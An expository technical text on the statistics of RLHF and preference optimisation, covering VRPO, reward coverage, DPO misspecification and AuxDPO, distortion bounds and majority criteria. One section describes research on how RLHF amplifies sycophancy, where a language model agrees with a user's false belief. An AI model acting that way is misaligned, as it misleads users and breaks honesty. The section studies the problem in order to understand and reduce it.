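Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the usual target, the pseudo-true parameter of a possibly wrong reward model, and try to estimate it more precisely. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), first trains a more flexible auxiliary model $\hat p$ of the preferences. With $\ell(y_1,y_2,z)$ as the usual loss for judgment $z$, it then minimises the average of

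$$\ell(y_1,y_2,z)-\sum_{u}\hat p(u\mid y_1,y_2)\,\ell(y_1,y_2,u)+\mathbb E_{y_1',y_2'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\sum_{u}\hat p(u\mid y_1',y_2')\,\ell(y_1',y_2',u).$$

The last two terms have the same mean if the annotated answers came from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so they cancel on average and leave the target unchanged. They remove the variation caused by which answers were drawn. That variation is the $(p-q)^2$ part of the sandwich variance, which is zero when the model is correct. The method therefore reduces the large-sample variance only under misspecification, and only if $\hat p$ approaches the true preferences.

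The resulting estimate can have lower variance than Duchi and Ruan's bound for the same target, because their bound treats the distribution of the answers as unknown, while VRPO assumes that the developer knows it. In the example with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, knowing the sampling plan reduced the variance by only about 4%.

Ye and colleagues also prove that the estimate is consistent if either $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ or $\hat p$ is correct, provided the reward model is also correct. If the reward model is wrong and the annotated answers came from another policy, the two extra terms may not cancel, and the target can change.

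On Anthropic's HH data, a GPT judge preferred VRPO's answers over DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons. Against the strongest of nine baselines, VRPO's win rate fell from 64% to 53% as sampling became more random. The gains were smaller on a summarisation task where the reference policy was only approximately right.

The variance theorem may not explain win rates this large. In the experiments, the researchers approximate the expectation in the last term by sampling a pair of answers for each prompt. A single fixed pair would add back as much variance as the middle term removes, so they must draw new pairs during training to reduce variance. The auxiliary model also labels these new answers, and this extra training data for the policy may account for part of the improvement.

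## From estimated rewards to a trained policy

An error in the estimated reward can cost a trained policy a great deal or nothing at all, depending on which answers it affects. For the KL-penalised objective $J$, the cost has a simple formula. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward $r$, and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for the estimate $\hat r$. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big(\hat r(y)-r(y)\big),$$

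where the approximation holds if the errors are small compared with $\beta$. An error that is the same for every answer costs nothing. Other errors count in proportion to how often the best policy would write the answers concerned, whereas maximum likelihood weights errors by how often annotators saw each pair.

If the preference model is correct and annotators compare a fixed set of answers often enough, an efficient reward estimate also gives an efficient policy. This can fail even when people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

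### An answer that annotators rarely compared

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the policy trained on the maximum likelihood reward stays bad no matter how many judgments the developer collects. The case has four answers, and the reward is $\theta^\top\phi$, with $\theta=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$.

| Answer | Features $\phi$ | True reward | Estimated reward after the misleading judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
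| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Of $N$ judgments, $N-1$ compare answers 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining judgment compares answers 2 and 3 and is the only evidence about the first feature. Answer 2 is worse than answer 3 but still wins with probability $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$. If answer 2 wins, maximum likelihood makes the first coefficient as large as permitted, which produces the values in the last column when $N$ is large. A policy that always gives the answer with the highest estimated reward then chooses answer 1 and loses one point of true reward compared with answer 4. The expected loss approaches 0.27 as $N$ grows, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for every $N>1$.

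This does not contradict the efficiency theorems, which assume that information about every relevant direction grows with $N$. Here, only one judgment provides information about the first coefficient, however large $N$ is. If annotators compared answers 2 and 3 in even 1% of judgments, the estimate would be consistent and the loss would go to zero.

The proposed remedy is pessimistic maximum likelihood. The developer first builds a confidence set around $\hat\theta$ that contains the true $\theta$ with high probability. The developer then values each policy at the lowest expected reward that any $\theta$ in the set gives it, and picks the policy with the highest value. In the example, as long as the set contains the true $\theta$, the pessimistic value of answer 1 cannot exceed its true reward of −0.9. Answer 3 has a value of exactly zero, so the policy never chooses answer 1. It chooses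 answer 4 once the many comparisons of answers 1 and 2 have shown that the second coefficient is positive.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss of the pessimistic policy is at most

$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2N}}\ \Big\|\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))-v\big]\Big\| .$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the comparisons, where $z$ is the difference between the two answers' features. $\pi^*$ is now the policy that always gives the best answer, and $v$ is a reference vector that the developer chooses. The norm is the coverage term. Divided by $\sqrt N$, it gives the standard error of the best policy's estimated reward relative to $v$, up to constants. The guarantee therefore requires good data only about the best policy, not about every policy the developer might consider. In the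 four-answer example, the coverage term is close to 1. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this dependence on $N$, $d$ and the coverage term by more than a constant factor. But that constant can be large, because $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

The choice of $v$ matters because comparisons give information only about differences between answers. If every answer shares a feature, comparisons give no information about its coefficient, and with $v=0$ the coverage term could be infinite. Subtracting the features of a common answer removes the shared part without changing which policy is best.

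A developer cannot directly compute this confidence set for a neural reward model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual KL penalty plays a similar role by keeping the policy near answers that the data cover. Whether it does depends on the reference policy. With $\beta=1$ and a reference that gives all four answers equal probability, the policy trained after the misleading judgment has an average reward of −0.74, compared with −0.45 for the reference. The penalty measures distance from the reference policy, which can often write answers that annotators have rarely compared.

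### Two nearly equal responses

Even with good coverage, a tiny change in the estimated rewards can switch the choice of a policy that always gives the response with the highest estimate. Suppose annotators compare two almost equally good responses $N$ times. The estimated difference in reward has a standard error of $2/\sqrt N$, or 0.1 with 400 judgments. If we set the reward of response 2 to zero and response 1 has true reward $\Delta$, the best attainable reward is $\max(\Delta,0)$, which has a kink at $\Delta=0$.

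Hirano and Porter (2009), in *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals*, study targets of this kind, including the expected outcome under the better of two medical treatments. They prove that if the target is not continuously differentiable in the local limit, no estimator is regular or locally asymptotically unbiased. For the bias result, local asymptotic normality reduces the problem near a tie to one Gaussian observation with mean $h$. Any estimator's expected value is then a smooth function of $h$, because the Gaussian density is smooth in $h$. But $\max(h,0)$ is not smooth, so no estimator's expected value can equal it for every $h$.

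The convolution theorem doesn't help here because it compares only regular estimators, and none exist. Correcting the bias doesn't solve the problem either. Hirano and Porter cite a proof that when no unbiased estimator exists, any sequence of estimators whose bias shrinks to zero everywhere must have variance that grows without limit.

The table shows what happens when the developer picks the response with the higher estimate and uses that estimate as the response's value. All quantities except the probability are in standard errors of the estimated lead.

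| True lead of the better response | Chance of choosing the worse one | Expected loss from the choice | Upward bias in the estimated best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | <0.01% | <0.001 | <0.001 |

When two responses are exactly tied, the choice between them is random, but either one gives the same reward. The expected loss is largest when the better response leads by about 0.75 standard errors, and even then it is only 0.017 with 400 judgments. Ties are therefore a more serious problem for theorems about the best reward than for the policy. The bias in the estimated value matters more when there are many candidates. If 100 responses are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest estimate exceeds the true reward by an average of about 2.5 standard errors of a single estimate.

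Statisticians have extended the theory to such cases. *Generalized van Trees inequality* (2024) develops minimax bounds for non-differentiable targets. Yang and Yuan (2026), in *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*, study the loss from a decision instead of the error in an estimate. In their problem, a decision maker chooses weights from a fixed convex set to maximise a weighted sum of unknown means, as policy training sets response probabilities to maximise average reward. With Gaussian data, optimising against the sample means attains the best possible local rate. The loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ where the best decision jumps as the means vary, and typically like $1/N$ where it changes smoothly.

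The KL penalty removes the jump. For two equally good responses and a reference policy that gives each the same probability, the formula at the start of this section gives an expected loss of $1/(2\beta N)$, as long as $\beta$ is well above the standard error. The loss is then proportional to the variance of the reward estimate. When $\beta$ is very small, the policy again almost always picks the response with the higher estimated reward.

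### DPO when the policy class is too small

Direct preference optimization uses one network for both the reward and the policy, so a limit on which policies the network can represent is also a limit on which rewards it can represent. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study what this does when people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\mathcal R^\beta$ the set of rewards $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ that the policy class can express. They show that DPO finds

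$$\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R^\beta}\ \sum_{x,y,y'}n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{r^*}(y,y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_r(y,y'\mid x)\big),$$

where $p_r$ is the pair probability that the reward $r$ implies and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons. This is the projection that defines the pseudo-true parameter. The misspecification comes from the network, not from anything unusual about people's preferences.

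Their example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and the policy has a single adjustable parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{(e^{\theta},\,e^{-\theta},\,1)}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1}.$$

Raising the probability of response 1 lowers that of response 2, so DPO can only express rewards of the form $(\alpha,-\alpha,0)$, with $\alpha=\beta\theta$. Comparisons of responses 1 and 2 favour a negative $\alpha$, which is the right direction. Comparisons of responses 1 and 3 favour a positive $\alpha$, because response 1 is better than response 3 and DPO can express this only by also lowering the reward of response 2. The table shows the resulting policies with $\beta=1$.

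| Method and share of comparisons on (1,2) : (1,3) : (2,3) | $\alpha$ | Probability of response 2, the best | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.43 | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| DPO, 1 : 10 : 1 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| DPO, almost all on (1,3) | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Separate reward model, any plan | −1.00 | 0.66 | 1.42 |

If the other two pairs get equal shares, DPO moves in the wrong direction once more than about 65% of comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Training then makes the best response less likely and lowers the average reward. A developer who first fits an unrestricted reward model recovers the true rewards under any comparison plan that connects the three responses. Optimising the same one-parameter policy against those rewards cannot make the objective worse than it was at the reference policy. DPO fails here even though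 the reference policy gives every response a substantial probability, so wide coverage doesn't protect it.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, that adds a free term $\delta(x,y)$ to the reward of each response. These terms must have no first-order effect on which policy in the class is best, which in the example means $\delta_1=\delta_2$. With $\alpha=-0.5$, $\delta_1=\delta_2=1.5$ and $\delta_3=0$, the total is exactly $(1,2,0)$, so the fit reproduces every pair probability and the comparison counts no longer matter. AuxDPO is guaranteed to approach the policy obtained from a separate reward model when $\beta$ is large. With $\beta=1$, its average reward in the example is 1.20, above that of DPO with equal sampling but below 1.42.

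On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions in many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% correctly before preference training. After training on a separate preference data set, accuracy was 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from the benchmark itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. These gains are useful but do not show that the explanation is right for large models. Gopalan and colleagues note that a large model usually has far more weights than there are judgments. If the gradients for the responses in the data are linearly independent, the only $\delta$ that meets the constraint exactly on those responses is zero. The practical method enforces the constraint through a penalty of finite strength, which still allows a nonzero $\delta$, so part of the improvement could come from this extra flexibility.

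### When the fitted reward reverses the average preference

Training a separate reward model does not help if the preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this problem for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's false belief. They show that weak optimisation makes a policy agree more often when agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones, with both averages taken over the original model's responses. They then ask when human preferences produce this reward gap.

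Their measure of bias, $B$, is the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing response to a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, $B$ and the reward gap have the same sign. If it is wrong, they can have opposite signs, and Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample. An example with four responses shows why. The original model writes two agreeing responses, A and A′, and two correcting ones, C and C′, all equally often. A is a blatant falsehood, and people prefer C to it 99% of the time. In the other three mixed pairs, they prefer the agreeing response 75% of the time, perhaps because it sounds friendlier. They are evenly split between two responses of the same kind.

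The average log-odds over the four mixed pairs are

$$B=\frac{-\log 99+3\log 3}{4}\approx-0.32,$$

so by this measure people favour correction. But agreeing responses win 56.5% of the mixed comparisons, because a 99% loss subtracts much less from a win rate than it does from average log-odds. Maximum likelihood matches wins. When annotators see all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are 0.53 for A′, 0.25 for C, −0.25 for A and −0.53 for C′. On average, agreeing responses score 0.28 *higher* than correcting ones.

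With $\beta=1$, training on these rewards raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 57%. If the developer instead used each response's average log-odds as its reward, the rate would fall to 42%. Which policy is better depends on how much weight one strong preference should have against three moderate ones. The developer unknowingly settles this question by choosing an estimator.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that the signs agree when $B$ is large enough compared with the model's error. If the true and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the fitted probabilities are wrong by $\varepsilon$ on average, then $|B|>\varepsilon/[\delta(1-\delta)]$ is enough. This condition is very hard to meet when some preferences are nearly unanimous. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.18 and $\delta$ is 0.01, so $|B|$ would have to exceed about 18 to meet it.

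Their experiments used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, public reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiments tested existing reward models, so they do not establish how often a reversal like the one above caused agreement to score higher.

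### Average utility when users differ

In the section on annotators who disagree, the fitted reward could rank responses differently from the mean reward. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility this can cost. They define the distortion of a training method as

$$\frac{\text{highest average utility of any permitted policy}}{\text{average utility of the policy that the method produces}},$$

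in the worst case over populations of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that the method may deliver only a fifth of what was possible.

Each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal $b$ times the difference in utility. A higher $b$ means more decisive users. With $b=5$, a user has a 99.3% chance of picking the best possible response over the worst. The analysis concerns one prompt, unlimited users and a policy class that can represent any distribution over responses. In the main setting, the developer draws both responses in a pair independently from the same distribution.

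The paper compares RLHF and DPO with Nash learning from human feedback. Nash learning skips the reward model and treats training as a game between two policies, in which a policy's payoff depends on how often people prefer its response to its opponent's. This produces a policy that no permitted opponent beats on average. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this setting because the policy class doesn't have the kind of limits that cause trouble in the previous example. The bounds in the table are for large $b$.

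| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $b$, at most of order $b^2$ | at least exponential in $b$ |
| Nash learning | about $b/2$ | about $b/2$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least about $b/2$ | at least about $b/2$ |

The last row holds because anonymous comparisons do not determine mean utility. The exact bound is $\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$, which is 1.08 for $b=1$, 2.5 for $b=5$ and 5.0 for $b=10$. The loss is small when choices are noisy. Without a KL limit, Nash learning attains the bound, including its lower-order terms.

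Without a KL limit, RLHF gives the response with the highest Borda count. With a limit, the policy must trade responses off against each other, so it also depends on the sizes of the fitted reward gaps, which can be badly wrong when users differ. This is probably why the bound becomes much worse. If the developer draws the two responses in a correlated way, the distortion of RLHF is unbounded, even for a fixed $b$.

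In the earlier example with two types of user and three responses, response 2 has the highest mean reward and narrowly wins a majority vote against each of the others. Nash learning without a KL limit therefore gives response 2 whatever the sampling plan, while RLHF gives response 1 under equal sampling. But Nash learning does not account for a minority having much more at stake. In the earlier example of a response that 10% of people find offensive, it gives that response, as RLHF does.

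These are worst-case results, so they do not show how much utility a typical deployment loses. Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero utility is set. If the best policy has an average utility of 0.10 and the trained one 0.02, the distortion is 5. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utilities would not change anyone's choices, but it would reduce the distortion to about 1.15. The comparison between methods is more informative than the size of any one bound, and it favours Nash learning if average utility is the goal.

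### When RLHF satisfies majority criteria

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reply to a related criticism from social choice theory. A voting rule is Condorcet consistent if it ranks first any option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. It is pairwise majority consistent if it returns the whole majority ranking whenever the majority preferences form one. Reward modelling does not satisfy either criterion in general. For the corrected answer in the section on intransitive preferences, the majority ranking is 1, 2, 3, but maximum likelihood converges to 1, 3, 2.

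Xiao and colleagues point out that developers usually collect at most one label per comparison. They prove that RLHF then satisfies both criteria, even if the labels contain cycles. This is easiest to see when every pair of responses has exactly one label. The design is then balanced, so the score equations rank responses by their number of wins, which is the Copeland rule. A response that wins all its comparisons comes first, and if the labels contain no cycle, the ranking matches their order exactly. If a developer has several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing them with their majority vote before fitting, which gives the same guarantees.

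With one label per pair, though, the "majority" is the one person who supplied that label. For the corrected answer, three single labels all match the population's majority only $0.9\times0.55\times0.6\approx30\%$ of the time. Collecting more labels and fitting them separately reduces the noise, but it also breaks the theorem's condition and moves the fit towards the Borda order.

Majority votes avoid this conflict. With 101 labels per pair, all three votes match the population's majority about 83% of the time, and this probability approaches one as the number of labels per pair grows. However, majority votes also make the fitted reward gaps too large, as the previous section explained.

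The result is also weaker for typical reward data, in which each answer appears in only one comparison. The winner of a single comparison trivially beats every answer it was compared with, so the theorem guarantees only that the reward model ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one. It does not establish how the model ranks answers that nobody compared.

Majority consistency and high average utility are different goals, so this reply does not remove the distortion bounds. In the offensive-response example, a rule that follows the majority must choose the response with the lower average utility. Xiao and colleagues themselves argue that criteria for picking a winner are not enough for a language model, which produces a distribution over responses. They propose a further criterion, group preference matching, which requires the distribution to represent subgroups' preferences fairly,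 and prove that standard RLHF does not satisfy it.
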